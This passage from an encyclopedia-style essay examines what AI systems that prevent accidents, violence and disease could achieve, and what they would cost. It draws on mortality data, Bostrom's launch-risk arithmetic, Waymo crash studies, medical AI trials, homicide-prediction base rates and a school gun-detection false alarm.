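# Societal consequences of AI systems that prevent most accidents, violence and disease

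## The idea of a society protected by machines

A society protected by machines is one in which AI systems prevent most of the accidents, violence and early disease that now kill and injure people. No such society exists, but parts of it do. Driverless cars carry passengers in several American cities, and software checks medical scans for early signs of disease. The rest is speculation, which people have debated since the 1940s. They disagree about how far machines could take such prevention, how it would affect economies, families and habits, whether people would lose anything worth keeping along with the danger, and whether they could ever switch the protection off. Economists, philosophers and novelists have all worked on these questions, often using the same words to mean different things.

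### What counts as protection

A *protective system* is an AI system, or a network of them, whose task is to prevent harm to people. A small example is a camera system that calls the lifeguard when a swimmer in a pool stops moving. Software that helps chemists look for a cancer drug doesn't count, even if it saves more lives, because its task ends before any patient is involved. Driverless taxis are a borderline case. Their task is to carry passengers, but they count because much of the difficulty is in not hitting anyone.

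Prevention happens before the harm. Courbage (2017) defines it, for economists, as an activity that comes before a loss and makes the loss less probable, and sets it apart from two other ways of handling a risk. A skier can avoid the risk of a skiing accident by giving up skiing, or pass the cost of an accident to an insurer. Insurance pays for the broken leg; it doesn't stop the leg from breaking. Treatment starts once the leg is broken. Punishment also comes late, since a court deals with what somebody has already done. (The *threat* of punishment does work in advance, by giving people a reason to hold back, but the decision stays with them. A fence around a reservoir keeps polluters out whatever they decide.)

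The boundary of prevention is a bit blurry. Seat belts count as prevention here because deaths and injuries are the losses that matter, and seat belts make them less likely. If the loss in question were the collision itself, which seat belts don't make less likely, economists would class them separately, as measures that reduce the size of a loss but not its probability.

Courbage's distinction between prevention and avoidance is important because mortality statistics don't capture it. A machine could bring skiing deaths down to zero by catching every skier who falls or by closing the slopes, but only the first method would let people keep skiing.

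### Three points at which to stop a harm

Take a man who has drunk too much at a party and means to drive home.

A friend might change a drunk man's mind about driving, so that he would rather take a taxi. This stops the harm at the motive. If he still wants to drive, a lock that tests his breath can keep the engine from starting, which stops the harm at the act. If the car starts and he drifts towards a pedestrian, automatic brakes can halt the car a metre short, which stops the harm at the effect.

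A protective system can change people's motives, block their acts or stop the harmful effects of those acts. Changing motives requires access to people's minds, through persuasion, upbringing, drugs or surgery. Blocking acts requires predicting which acts will lead to harm, and the prediction will often be wrong in individual cases. Most drunk drivers get home without hitting anyone, for example, but an ignition lock that detects alcohol stops them too. Stopping effects leaves people free until the last second, but the machine has to be present wherever harm might happen, fast enough to act and nearly always right, because there is no later chance to intervene. This approach may well require the most surveillance, even though it restricts people least.

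The scheme fits violence and most accidents better than it fits disease. A smoker has a motive and performs an act, but a child with leukaemia has done nothing to cause the illness, and a machine that prevents it interferes with nobody's choices. Objections based on freedom therefore apply only weakly to protective systems in much of medicine.

### Three degrees of prevention

The effects of prevention would depend on how much is prevented and on whether people still grow old. The *hazard rate* is the chance that a person alive at the start of a year will die before the end of it. *External causes* are causes of death other than disease, chiefly accidents, homicide and suicide. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, puts the hazard rate of healthy people aged 20 to 25 in developed countries at about 0.05 to 0.08 per cent, and notes that external causes account for most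 deaths at that age. The hazard rate rises steeply later in life, mostly because of disease.

*Partial prevention* is the present situation, in which machines prevent some harms in some places. Protected and unprotected people live side by side, so they can be compared, and people who dislike the protection can usually go without it.

*Near-complete prevention, ageing unchanged* is a hypothetical world with few accidents, little violence and little early disease, where people still age and die of old age. A 25-year-old's annual risk of death falls almost to nothing, but the risk still climbs in later life. Nearly everyone reaches old age, though few live far beyond it. Daily life would feel very different, since parents would almost never bury a child. The usual ages for schooling, work, retirement and inheritance could stay roughly the same.

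*Near-complete prevention, ageing treated* is the same world with medicine that also stops the hazard rate from rising with age. The timetable then goes. Bostrom supposes that everyone keeps the mortality of a healthy young adult, about 0.07 per cent a year, for good. Under a constant hazard rate the average remaining lifespan is one divided by the rate:

1 / 0.0007 ≈ 1,400 years

Individual lifespans would vary widely around this average. The same assumption implies that half of people would die within about 990 years and more than a third would outlive the average. Bostrom calls this average conservative because it leaves accidents, infections and suicides at the level young adults face today. If machines also removed 90% of this remaining risk, the same calculation would give an average of about 14,000 years.

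Of the two near-complete worlds, accident prevention matters more in the one where ageing no longer kills people. If people still age, saving someone from a car crash at 25 gives them perhaps sixty more years, but the average lifespan rises only a little because few people die that young. Without deaths from ageing, accidents and violence would cause a large share of the remaining deaths, and each victim would lose centuries of life. People would then have far stronger reasons to be careful, or to hand over more control to whatever keeps them safe.

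Bostrom's own use of these numbers shows how much hangs on the difference. He compares never building superintelligence with building it at once, at the price of a probability *x* that everyone dies immediately. If people now have 40 years left on average and would have 1,400 years after a success, launching raises life expectancy whenever

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any *x* below about 97 per cent. Bostrom also considers a gain of only 20 years, perhaps because ageing stays untreated. Put 60 in place of 1,400, with the quality of life unchanged, and the limit drops to about 33 per cent. The calculation counts only the lifespans of people already alive and leaves future generations out, so it doesn't settle whether anyone should take such a gamble. But an argument that holds in one of these worlds can easily fail in the other. The worry that a thousand-year life would become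 tedious, for instance, is no objection at all to a world in which people die at ninety.

### Interference, self-government and rule

Most of the moral argument relies on a few ideas from philosophy and political theory, including paternalism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* suggests that an act is paternalistic if it interferes with a person's liberty or autonomy, is done without that person's consent, and is done only because of a belief that it will do that person good. A ban on swimming at a beach with no lifeguard is an everyday example.

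The word "only" in the third condition matters a lot for protective systems. A machine that stops one person from stabbing another isn't paternalistic, because it acts for the victim's sake. The breath-test lock protects pedestrians as well as the drinker, so on a strict reading it isn't paternalistic either, though the encyclopedia raises the question of whether the condition is too strict. The charge of paternalism applies to machines that keep people from climbing cliffs, taking drugs or killing themselves, but it doesn't apply to machines that prevent murder, which may be open to other objections.

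Philosophers also distinguish soft from hard paternalism, usually with John Stuart Mill's example of a man about to step onto a damaged bridge. A soft paternalist would hold him back only long enough to find out whether he knows about the damage, and would then let him cross even if he might die. A hard paternalist would sometimes stop him even if he knew. Engineers could design a protective system to let people proceed once they understand the danger, or to stop them anyway.

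*Autonomy* is the capacity and the standing to direct one's own life by one's own judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) distinguishes it from freedom, which concerns whether people can act on their desires, while autonomy concerns whether those desires are their own. The breath-test lock takes away some of the drinker's freedom but doesn't change his desires. A drug that removed his wish to drive drunk would leave him free to do anything he wanted, but somebody else would have partly determined what he wanted.

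A drug that made people peaceful could damage their autonomy even if they were glad of its effect. On one influential view it would not, because a desire is a person's own if they endorse it on reflection. But the drug might also make people pleased to be peaceful, and then their approval would be poor evidence that nobody had wronged them.

The *standing* part of the definition is separate from all this. Adults have a claim to run their own lives even when they run them badly, and young children mostly don't. Treating a competent adult as a child denies that claim even if the adult ends up healthier.

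*Guardianship* is a form of government, unlike paternalism, which describes particular acts and policies. Dahl (1998), in *On Democracy*, takes the term from Plato and uses it for rule by experts who commit themselves to the general good and know better than ordinary people how to achieve it. Dahl calls this the major rival to democratic ideas. It is harder to dismiss than plain tyranny because would-be guardians can accept that everyone's good matters equally and deny only that ordinary people are competent to look after it. In return, they ask for exclusive authority, so guardianship here also means rule that does not answer to the people under it.

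Dahl had human rulers in mind, and a sceptic can always doubt that any group of humans knows that much better than the rest. The doubt is weaker if the guardian is a *superintelligence*, an AI system "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field" (Bostrom's 1997 definition, quoted by TerminalAwareness, Trenor and Sotala). People who want to govern themselves would then need an argument that doesn't depend on their being better at it.

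A protective system need not be superintelligent. The pool camera and driverless taxis are not. Superintelligence is relevant mostly to near-complete protection, which includes curing nearly every disease and perhaps ageing. Bostrom expects that superintelligence could do both, but this is a forecast about a machine that nobody has yet examined.

### Where the question came from

The idea of a society protected by machines appeared first in science fiction. In Jack Williamson's novelette "With Folded Hands" (1947), robots guard people from harm by forbidding anything risky. Stanisław Lem imagined a medical procedure that removes aggression in *Return from the Stars* (1961) and swarms of tiny machines that stop a blow before it lands in *Observation on the Spot* (1982). Academics took up related questions from the 2000s. Bioethicists argued over whether medicine should treat ageing itself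 and whether drugs should be used to improve people's moral conduct. Economists began to model how much a society would pay for longer lives. Bostrom cites a 2007 paper by Hall and Jones, who argued that as people get richer, extra consumption adds less and less while extra years of life keep their value, so spending shifts towards health. AI theorists considered how a protective machine might be designed. Ben Goertzel, for example, proposed a "Nanny AI", which LessWrong describes as a general AI that would protect humanity while delaying a runaway growth of machine intelligence.

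Some evidence on machines that prevent harm became available in the 2020s, when companies put driverless cars on public roads and, along with outside researchers, counted the crashes. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, reported in September 2026 that over 270 million miles its cars had 95 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse than human benchmarks would predict. No comparable data exist for near-complete prevention, so most ideas about it still come from the older literature.

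### What the claims rest on

Claims about present systems, such as Waymo's, rest on measurement, but they also depend on an estimate of how many crashes human drivers would have had in the same places. They also hold only for the conditions tested. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' caution that the cars travel only on pre-mapped urban roads, so the result doesn't automatically apply to a mountain track, let alone to violence or disease.

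Claims about populations and economies under near-complete prevention rest on models. The figure of 1,400 years, for example, combines the hazard rate of young adults with the assumption that this rate could stay constant for centuries. The rate comes from actuarial tables and is among the most reliable social statistics, but its precision does not make the assumption more likely. Models can show how results change with the assumptions, as when the acceptable risk in Bostrom's comparison falls from 97 to 33 per cent.

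Philosophers mostly use thought experiments to ask whether a protected life would be a good one. Two examples are Mill's bridge and Robert Nozick's experience machine, a tank in which people float while seeming to have wonderful experiences. Many readers feel they would refuse to get in, which is some evidence that they care about more than how their lives feel from the inside. It's weaker evidence about what people would think after growing up in a protected world, since these readers didn't grow up in one. Fiction is also limited as evidence because the novelist decides how the machines behave, so a story can make a danger vivid without giving any reason to think it probable.

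## How much death and injury machines could prevent

### What people die of now

Most deaths come from disease, usually late in life. The World Health Organization (WHO) publishes the standard estimates. WHO's *The top 10 causes of death* (2026) estimates that 61 million people died worldwide in 2023, and WHO's *Injuries and violence* (2024) attributes about 4.4 million deaths a year to all injuries, including car crashes, falls, murder and war. WHO's *Road deaths fall by 21% globally but stronger action is needed* (2026) gives a newer figure for road crashes alone, 1.16 million deaths in 2025.

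| Cause | Deaths a year | Share of all deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Ischaemic heart disease (blocked arteries) | 9.5 million | 16% |
| Stroke | 6.8 million | 11% |
| All injuries | 4.4 million | nearly 8% |
| Chronic obstructive pulmonary disease | 3.6 million | 6% |
| Lower respiratory infections | 2.7 million | 4% |
| Alzheimer's disease and other dementias | 2.1 million | 3% |
| Diabetes | 2.0 million | 3% |
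| Road crashes (part of injuries) | 1.2 million | 2% |
| Suicide (part of injuries) | about 0.7 million | 1% |
| Homicide (part of injuries) | about 0.4 million | under 1% |

Cancer would come near the top if WHO didn't list it organ by organ. All cancers together kill about 10 million people a year.

A system that stopped every accident, murder, suicide and war would prevent less than a tenth of all deaths. It would prevent a far larger share of deaths among the young, because road crashes are the leading cause of death between the ages of 5 and 29, and homicide and suicide are both in the top five. Injuries also disable many people without killing them. WHO estimates that injuries and violence account for about 10 per cent of all years lived with disability.

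In low-income countries, seven of the ten leading causes of death are communicable diseases, including malaria and tuberculosis. Doctors already know how to prevent or treat most of these. Deaths from HIV and AIDS have fallen by 62 per cent since 2000, and AI had little to do with it. A good part of early death is therefore a problem of money and delivery, which a cleverer machine may or may not help with. (The counts are also shakiest in these countries, because many of them lack reliable systems for recording who died and why.)

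### Why removing one cause adds so little

Demographers have a standard method for estimating how much longer people would live without a given cause of death. They start with an ordinary life table, which gives life expectancy at birth. To calculate it, they take 100,000 imaginary newborns, apply the current death rate for each age in turn, and divide the total years lived by 100,000. For a *cause-deleted* life table, they subtract one cause from the death rate at every age and repeat the calculation. Someone who avoids a fatal car crash at 25 as a result stays in the table and can still die of a stroke at 70.

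*Increases in United States life expectancy through reductions in injury-related death* (Kegler, Baldwin and colleagues, 2017) calculates that life expectancy in the United States in 2012 would have been 80.3 years instead of 78.8 if no one had died from injury. Men would have gained 2.0 years and women 0.8.

The official report *United States Life Tables Eliminating Certain Causes of Death, 1999–2001* (2013) estimates how much life expectancy would rise if each of 33 causes of death were eliminated separately. Eliminating heart disease would add almost 4 years, and eliminating cancer would add more than 3. Eliminating external causes would add much less. Kegler and colleagues quote earlier estimates, also from 1999–2001 data, that life expectancy at birth would rise by 0.84 years without accidents, 0.26 years without suicide and 0.20 years (about ten weeks) without homicide.

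Eliminating deaths from injury would add only a year and a half to American life expectancy, even though injury is the leading cause of death between the ages of 1 and 44, mainly because few people die at those ages. About 2.54 million Americans died in 2012, and only 152,400 of them, or 6 per cent, were between 1 and 44. Injuries killed 78,800 of these, a little over half. Most of the other people who died of injuries were older, so preventing their deaths would have saved fewer years of life. Heart disease kills many more people than injuries do, but mostly late in life, when another illness would often have killed them soon afterwards.

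The method assumes that removing one cause of death leaves the risks from the others unchanged, which is unlikely to be quite right. People who die of drug overdoses, for instance, probably face higher risks from other causes too, so saving them would add fewer years than the table implies. *The adult mortality profile by cause of death*, which applies the method to ten Latin American countries, describes the results as a counterfactual exercise rather than a forecast.

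Adding up the gains in life expectancy from removing each cause of death also generally understates the gain from removing them together, because someone saved from heart disease may live long enough to die of cancer. In the extreme case, removing any one cause gives a modest gain, but removing all of them would mean nobody died. Cause-deleted life tables therefore give good estimates for a machine that prevents car crashes but poor ones for a machine that prevents nearly everything.

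An adult's risk of dying doubles about every eight years, a pattern that the actuary Benjamin Gompertz described in 1825. If machines halved the risk of death at every age, a 78-year-old would face the risk that a 70-year-old faces today, and people would live about eight years longer. A 90 per cent cut is a little over three halvings, so it would add about 27 years, raising life expectancy from 79 to about 106 in a country where it is now 79. These estimates are rough because death rates depart from the pattern at very high ages, but they show how strongly ageing limits even extremely good prevention.

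Life expectancy is a poor measure of what accident prevention is worth to the people it saves. Kegler and colleagues estimated what would happen if the United States lowered its injury death rate to that of New York, the state with the lowest rate. About 48,400 fewer people would die each year, and the country would avoid $61 billion in medical costs and lost work, but life expectancy would rise by only 0.41 years.

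### What accident prevention adds once ageing stops

If medicine stopped the risk of death from rising with age, everyone would keep a young adult's annual risk of 0.0007, from which Bostrom calculates an average lifespan of 1,400 years. Young adults die mostly of external causes, so accidents and violence would become the main causes of death left to prevent.

Bostrom doesn't give an exact figure for the external share. If it is two thirds, and machines prevent 90 per cent of it, the remaining annual risk is

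0.0007 × (1 − 2/3 × 0.9) = 0.00028

and the average remaining life is 1 / 0.00028, or about 3,600 years. Other levels of protection give the following averages.

| External deaths prevented | Remaining annual risk | Average remaining life |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00070 | 1,400 years |
| 50% | 0.00047 | 2,100 years |
| 90% | 0.00028 | 3,600 years |
| 100% | 0.00023 | 4,300 years |

If people did not age, preventing the last tenth of external deaths would add about 700 years to the average life, as much as preventing the first half. This is because the average life would be one divided by the yearly risk of death, so the same reduction in risk adds more years when little risk remains. The effect does not appear when people age. In the calculation by Kegler and colleagues, preventing half of all injury deaths adds 0.73 years and preventing all of them adds 1.5, so the second half adds about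 as much as the first.

Preventing 90 per cent of injury deaths would add a little over a year to the average American life today. If people did not age, it would add about 2,100 years. The difference is very large even if the exact numbers are doubtful.

The two-thirds share is an assumption. The measured share for Americans aged 1 to 44 was 51.7 per cent, which would lower the average in the 90 per cent case from 3,600 years to about 2,700. The share at age 20 is probably higher than 51.7 per cent, because people in their early forties die of disease more often than 20-year-olds do.

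A bigger weakness is that these death rates come from ordinary years. Suppose that once a century, on average, a war or a pandemic kills one person in twenty. That adds 0.0005 to the average annual risk, and the 3,600 years fall to about 1,300. For people who had stopped ageing and hardly ever had accidents, most of the remaining risk would come from rare disasters, and actuarial tables don't show how often those happen. Preventing wars for a thousand years may also be much harder than preventing car crashes for that long.

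### How large a gamble the gain would justify

Bostrom's limit of 97 per cent on the acceptable risk of launching superintelligence at once, rather than never, assumes that life is equally good before and after. A more general version of his rule also counts the quality of life:

*x* < 1 − (*q*₀ × *m*₁) / (*q*₁ × *m*₀)

Here *x* is the probability that everyone dies, *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the annual risks of death before and after a successful launch, and *q*₀ and *q*₁ are the quality of life before and after. If quality of life stays the same, the fraction is 40 / 1,400, which gives the original limit. If life afterwards were twice as good, the limit would rise only to 98.6 per cent, because it was already close to 100 per cent.

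Doubt about the medicine weakens the argument less than one might expect. Suppose a launch that doesn't kill everyone has only a one in ten chance of giving people the 1,400-year life, and otherwise leaves them with the 40 years they have now. The average is then 176 years, and the limit is still about 77 per cent, because even a small chance of 1,400 years raises the average a lot.

The limit depends much more on how people value distant years. Many people care less about a year of life in the 2700s than about next year, and economists represent this with a discount rate. At Bostrom's medium rate of 3 per cent a year, the 1,400-year life in the simple comparison is worth about 33 years and the 40-year life about 18. The limit therefore drops from 97 per cent to about 44, which is still an enormous risk to accept.

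Bostrom also considers how long to wait before launching. Waiting lets researchers make the system safer, but people go on dying in the meantime. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to reach the capability quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before using it fully. The case for haste weakens if ordinary medicine improves. If people could count on a 90 per cent drop in age-related decline within five years, he writes, it might make sense to wait 50 years for a safer launch, because most people alive today could still expect to live to see it.

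Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects to the whole exercise because it leaves out future generations, who would never live if humanity went extinct. Bostrom says openly that he has left them for later work, but Haggstrom thinks this isn't good enough, because readers with power may accept the conclusion and ignore the restriction. If future people matter even roughly as much as present ones, the 97 per cent limit is useless as a guide to policy.

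Haggstrom also complains that Bostrom models what would be good for people and pays too little attention to what they want. He suspects that few people would accept even a 1 per cent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000. Bostrom partly addresses this by noting that most people would refuse a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately, and by including models in which extra years bring diminishing benefits. The recommended waits are longer in these models, but his general result still holds.

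Neither change deals with consent. Bostrom accepts that the old and the sick have reason to prefer an earlier launch than the young and healthy do, so any single date would impose a gamble on some people who would turn it down. Haggstrom wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to agree first. This seems to be his strongest objection. Bostrom compares the launch to surgery, and a surgeon needs the patient's consent even when a risky operation would be good for the patient.

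### What driverless cars have achieved

Driverless cars provide the best evidence so far of how much harm a machine can prevent. The peer-reviewed *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) covers 56.7 million miles that Waymo's cars drove with nobody at the wheel, up to January 2025. It uses police records to estimate how often human drivers crash in the same places, on the same types of road and in the same types of vehicle. Its data on Waymo's crashes, which it sorts into eleven types, come from reports that the American road-safety regulator requires.

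The largest reduction was at intersections, where vehicle-to-vehicle crashes with any reported injury were 96 per cent less frequent than the human benchmark (confidence interval 87 to 99 per cent). Injury crashes involving pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists were also less frequent. The cars did not do significantly worse than humans in any of the eleven crash types.

Waymo's own tally covered 271.3 million miles by the end of June 2026. It shows 95 per cent fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than the human benchmark, or about 3 where human drivers would have had about 58. Crashes with any injury were 82 per cent below the benchmark. The reduction was smallest for injury crashes in which one vehicle ran into the back of another, at 48 per cent. That may be because a car can do little to stop the driver behind from hitting it.

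The percentages depend on the human benchmark as well as on the car. The reduction in injury crashes was 90 per cent in San Francisco and 65 per cent in Los Angeles, but Waymo's own crash rates in the two cities were similar, at 0.67 and 0.86 per million miles. The estimated human rates differed much more, at 6.71 and 2.49. The company also raises the human rate to allow for the estimated 32 per cent of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without this adjustment, the overall reduction would still be about 74 per cent, instead of 82.

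Waymo chose the methods and has an obvious interest in the outcome, but it publishes enough data for outsiders to repeat the analysis, and insurers' claims records offer another check. The data's narrow coverage is a more serious limit, because the human benchmarks exclude freeways and the cars work in a few American cities that Waymo has mapped in advance.

The miles driven so far are also too few to say much about deaths. American drivers kill, on average, about 1.2 people per 100 million miles. If a fleet drove 271 million miles without a single death, the usual statistical test could only show that its true rate was probably below 1.1 per 100 million, barely better than the human average. Showing directly that deaths had fallen by 95 per cent would take several billion miles. It is reasonable to expect a car that avoids nearly all serious crashes to avoid most fatal ones too, but this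 is an inference from injury data.

Putting such cars everywhere would not end road deaths either. More than half of people killed on the roads are walking, cycling or riding a motorcycle, and motorcyclists alone make up nearly a third. A driverless car can avoid hitting a motorcyclist, but it can't stop him from skidding into a wall. WHO's *Road traffic injuries* (2026) also reports that 92 per cent of road deaths happen in low- and middle-income countries, where robotaxi fleets are a long way off.

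The global rate of road deaths fell by 21 per cent between 2011 and 2025, even though the world added more than a billion motor vehicles. WHO credits safer road systems, and reports that a good helmet cuts a motorcyclist's risk of dying in a crash more than sixfold. Deaths fell by 36 per cent in WHO's European region but rose by 17 per cent in its African region. If all these methods, including driverless cars, prevented 90 per cent of road deaths, about a million fewer people would die each year, a reduction of about 1.7 per cent in deaths from all causes.

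### What AI has achieved in medicine

Disease causes most deaths, but the evidence that AI prevents these deaths is weaker than the evidence that it prevents crashes. The best trials are of screening and diagnosis, where software can find an illness early enough for doctors to treat it.

The largest such trial is MASAI, a Swedish study of breast cancer screening with about 106,000 women. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The trial randomly assigned half of the women to a procedure in which software scored each image for risk, then sent most images to one radiologist and the riskiest to two. Hernström and colleagues (2025) reported that this procedure found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for ordinary reading, and reduced the radiologists' reading by 44 per cent.

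Screening can find more cancers without preventing more deaths, because some tumours grow so slowly that they would never have hurt anyone, and finding those only leads to unnecessary treatment. A better test is to count the cancers that turn up between screenings, since many of these are dangerous ones that screening missed. In MASAI trial results published in January 2026, there were 1.55 such cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. The difference favours AI but could easily be due to chance. The trial did establish that screening with AI does no worse on this measure and takes much less work, which is valuable where radiologists are scarce. It hasn't yet shown that fewer women die.

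A trial in Taiwan did measure deaths. Lin and colleagues (2024), in *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality*, tested software that reads the electrical trace of a patient's heart and warns the doctor if the patient seems likely to die soon. Among nearly 16,000 hospital patients, 3.6 per cent died within 90 days when doctors received the warnings and 4.3 per cent when they didn't. That is about seven fewer deaths per 1,000 patients. The result only just passed the usual test of statistical significance, and other hospitals would need to repeat it before anyone could rely on the size of the effect. Still, it is the kind of evidence that a claim about preventing death needs. (Whether doctors who lean on such software get worse at working without it is a separate question.)

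AI-designed drugs, which affect how much disease a protected society would have left, are at an earlier stage. One of the best documented is rentosertib, which is meant to treat a disease that scars the lungs. AI software helped choose both the protein the drug targets and the molecule itself. Xu and colleagues (2025) gave the drug or a placebo to 71 patients for 12 weeks. The amount of air patients could breathe out rose by about 98 millilitres on the highest dose and fell by about 20 on the placebo. This is encouraging, but a trial of that size is mainly a check on safety, and 12 weeks is too short to learn whether patients live longer.

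Even a drug that works takes years to affect national death rates. Bostrom is very optimistic about what superintelligence could do for medicine, but he doubts that AI systems just short of it would reduce deaths quickly, because new treatments must go through long clinical trials and then take more time to reach people worldwide.

### Forecasts of a cure for most disease

Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, made the best-known optimistic forecast in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He forecast 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within 5 to 10 years. He thought this progress could prevent or cure nearly all infectious diseases, eliminate most cancer and double the human lifespan to about 150.

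Results since 2024 can't confirm or refute Amodei's prediction, because his decade starts only when AI reaches the level of what he calls a "country of geniuses" in a data centre. The systems behind rentosertib and the MASAI software were much weaker. According to Haggstrom, Amodei expects AI to reach that level perhaps as soon as late 2026, though it may take a few years longer.

The trials do show where the forecast could fail. MASAI enrolled its first women in 2021 and had reported nothing on deaths by January 2026, and faster thinking would not have made the cancers appear sooner. Amodei replies that trials are slow partly because most drugs barely work, and that a trial could quickly show the benefit of a drug with a large effect. This is plausible for people who are already very ill, but less convincing for prevention, because healthy people die so rarely that a trial has to be very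 large or very long to detect any difference. The problem would be worst for a treatment for ageing, unless regulators accepted some early sign, such as a blood test result, in place of evidence of longer lives.

*Implausibility of Radical Life Extension in Humans in the Twenty-First Century* (Olshansky et al., 2024) is much gloomier. It uses death records from 1990 to 2019 for the United States, Hong Kong and the eight countries with the longest-lived populations. Life expectancy was still rising in most of them, but more slowly than before. The paper concludes that unless medicine can slow ageing itself, no more than about 15 per cent of women and 5 per cent of men are likely to reach 100.

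The cause-deleted tables show the same obstacle. As more people survive to old age, curing any one disease gives them less extra time before another kills them, so each further year of life expectancy requires a larger cut in death rates. The slowdown was measured over thirty years of ordinary medicine, so it is weak evidence about what much more capable AI might discover, and Olshansky and colleagues make their conclusion conditional on ageing continuing as before. Amodei could accept every number in their paper and still expect a lifespan of 150, because he thinks AI will find a way to change how people age.

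## What preventing violence would require

Preventing murder is a harder task for a machine than driving a car safely. A driver who is about to hit a cyclist nearly always wants to miss, and the cyclist will gladly get out of the way, whereas a murderer wants the harm to happen. He can also adapt to precautions, unlike ice on a road, which doesn't change when cars get better brakes. If a school installs cameras, he can hide the gun until he is inside or wait for his victim somewhere else.

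A potential attacker also has rights. A council can grit a road because it suspects frost, but in most countries the police can't lock a man up for a murder he might commit next year. The police usually have to wait until he makes a threat, gathers weapons or attempts the act. By then the evidence against him is much stronger, but there is less time to stop him. A protective AI system could act at any stage, by predicting who will be violent, by detecting preparations and alerting someone, or by physically blocking the act.

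### Predicting who will kill

Murder is rare, which makes it very hard to predict. The world has about 400,000 homicides a year among 8 billion people, or about 50 per million. Suppose that 50 of 1,000,000 adults will kill someone in the next year, and that a test identifies 90 per cent of them but wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will kill | 45 | 5 | 50 |
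| Will not kill | about 10,000 | about 989,950 | 999,950 |
| Total | about 10,045 | about 989,955 | 1,000,000 |

The chance that a flagged person is a future killer is 45 / 10,045, or about 0.45 per cent. The test sounds excellent, yet it is wrong about more than 99 in every 100 people it flags. Catching all 50 killers would barely change this, because the trouble comes from the million people who aren't killers. For a flag to have even odds of being right, the test could wrongly flag only 45 of them:

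45 / 999,950 ≈ 0.0045 per cent

That is one false alarm for every 22,000 innocent people. Predictions based on a person's past and circumstances seem unlikely ever to be that accurate.

A second test would help if its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first. If it were equally accurate, it would leave about 40 killers and 100 innocent people flagged, so 29 per cent of the remaining flags would be right. But both tests would probably flag a man with a violent record and a drinking problem, even if he were never going to kill. The police could also test only people in a more dangerous group. If one person in a hundred in that group were going to kill, nearly half of the flags would be right, but such groups hardly exist, and the police would miss every killer outside them.

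The British government has tried to build a predictor of this kind. *UK Ministry of Justice secretly developing murder prediction system* describes a Homicide Prediction Project that began in January 2023. Statewatch, a civil liberties group, based it on documents obtained through freedom of information requests. Greater Manchester Police shared data on between 100,000 and 500,000 people, including victims, witnesses and missing people as well as suspects. The ministry expected "health markers", such as records of mental illness, addiction and self-harm, to be especially useful for prediction.

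The Ministry of Justice told Statewatch that the project was studying which characteristics make offenders more likely to kill, according to Euronews' *Can governments stop killings before they happen?* (2025). The ministry's own documents also mention "future operationalisation", which suggests that somebody had practical use in mind. Neither the ministry's replies nor Statewatch's account gives a figure for the tool's accuracy. When Statewatch's researcher asked for any internal reviews, the ministry replied that there had been none (*Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request*, 2024).

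A less ambitious system, the Offender Assessment System (OASys), is already used daily in England and Wales to estimate how likely people in prison or on probation are to reoffend. The scores influence sentencing, prison categories and decisions about release. Statewatch's *Over 1,300 people profiled daily by Ministry of Justice AI system* reports that prisoners have struggled to correct false information in their records. The ministry's own research found that the predictions were less accurate for Black, Asian and mixed-ethnicity offenders than for white ones. Reoffending is far more common than murder, so the base-rate problem is milder here, but an error can still keep someone in prison longer.

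A good prediction doesn't prevent violence if nobody knows how to act on it. In 2013 the Chicago police drew up a list of 426 people whom a computer model rated most likely to be involved in a shooting. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, later compared them with similar people who weren't on the list. Those on it were no less likely to be shot or killed, but were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. The police may have used the list to find suspects.

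Other software predicts where crimes will happen, so the police do not have to judge individuals in advance. A randomised trial in Los Angeles found that patrols guided by such software reduced crime by about 7 per cent, although some of the researchers had founded a company that sold it. A RAND trial in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no significant effect on property crime. Both trials dealt mainly with burglary and theft, so they provide little evidence about murder.

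### Detecting weapons

A visible gun is much better evidence than a criminal record. Many American schools now use software that looks for guns in security camera footage. *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) describes the version sold by Omnilert, a company in Virginia. The software finds objects that resemble firearms and estimates how likely each one is to be a threat. Omnilert's staff check the more likely ones and pass them to the school's security officials, who decide whether to involve the police. Baltimore County in Maryland has connected more than 7,000 cameras in its 165 schools to the system.

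Baltimore County Public Schools' *Staff and Community Update* (2025) reports that at 7:04 p.m. on 20 October 2025 the software sent an alert about a student holding a bag of Doritos outside Kenwood High School. Safety officials had reviewed and cancelled the alert by 7:06, but at 7:17 the principal reported it to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct. The first police officer arrived at 7:23, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon.

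Police drew their guns on the student. Four teenagers later sued Omnilert, the county, school officials and police officers, alleging that the police also made them kneel, handcuffed them and searched them. The Baltimore Banner reports that the state's inspector general for education found no sign of bias in the alert and concluded that the student's hand movement, not the bag, had set it off. The inspector general also called for more training.

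The software raised a false alarm, and people corrected it within two minutes. The danger arose because a second chain of people kept acting on the alert. Human review, the usual safeguard against false alarms, only works if the cancellation reaches everyone who received the alert.

The county had another false alarm the following month at Parkville High School, where police searched and found no weapon, according to Hoodline's *False Alarm at Parkville High School Questions AI Security* (2025). But software in another district identified six real firearms, according to Carder's *Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?* (2026). None of these reports gives the number of false alarms per real gun or the number of guns the software missed, so readers cannot work out from them how accurate the software is.

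Large camera networks can also produce many false alarms even when the error rate is low. If each of Baltimore County's 7,000 cameras produced one false alarm a year, officials would have to review about 19 every day. One per camera per decade would still mean about two a day. Reviewers who see only umbrellas and phones for months may start to cancel alerts without looking closely, or ask the company to make the software less sensitive. Cameras also can't detect a pistol inside a rucksack. An attacker who knows about the software can keep his gun hidden until he starts shooting, so the school would get a faster alarm but no advance warning.

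### Reading threats in private conversations

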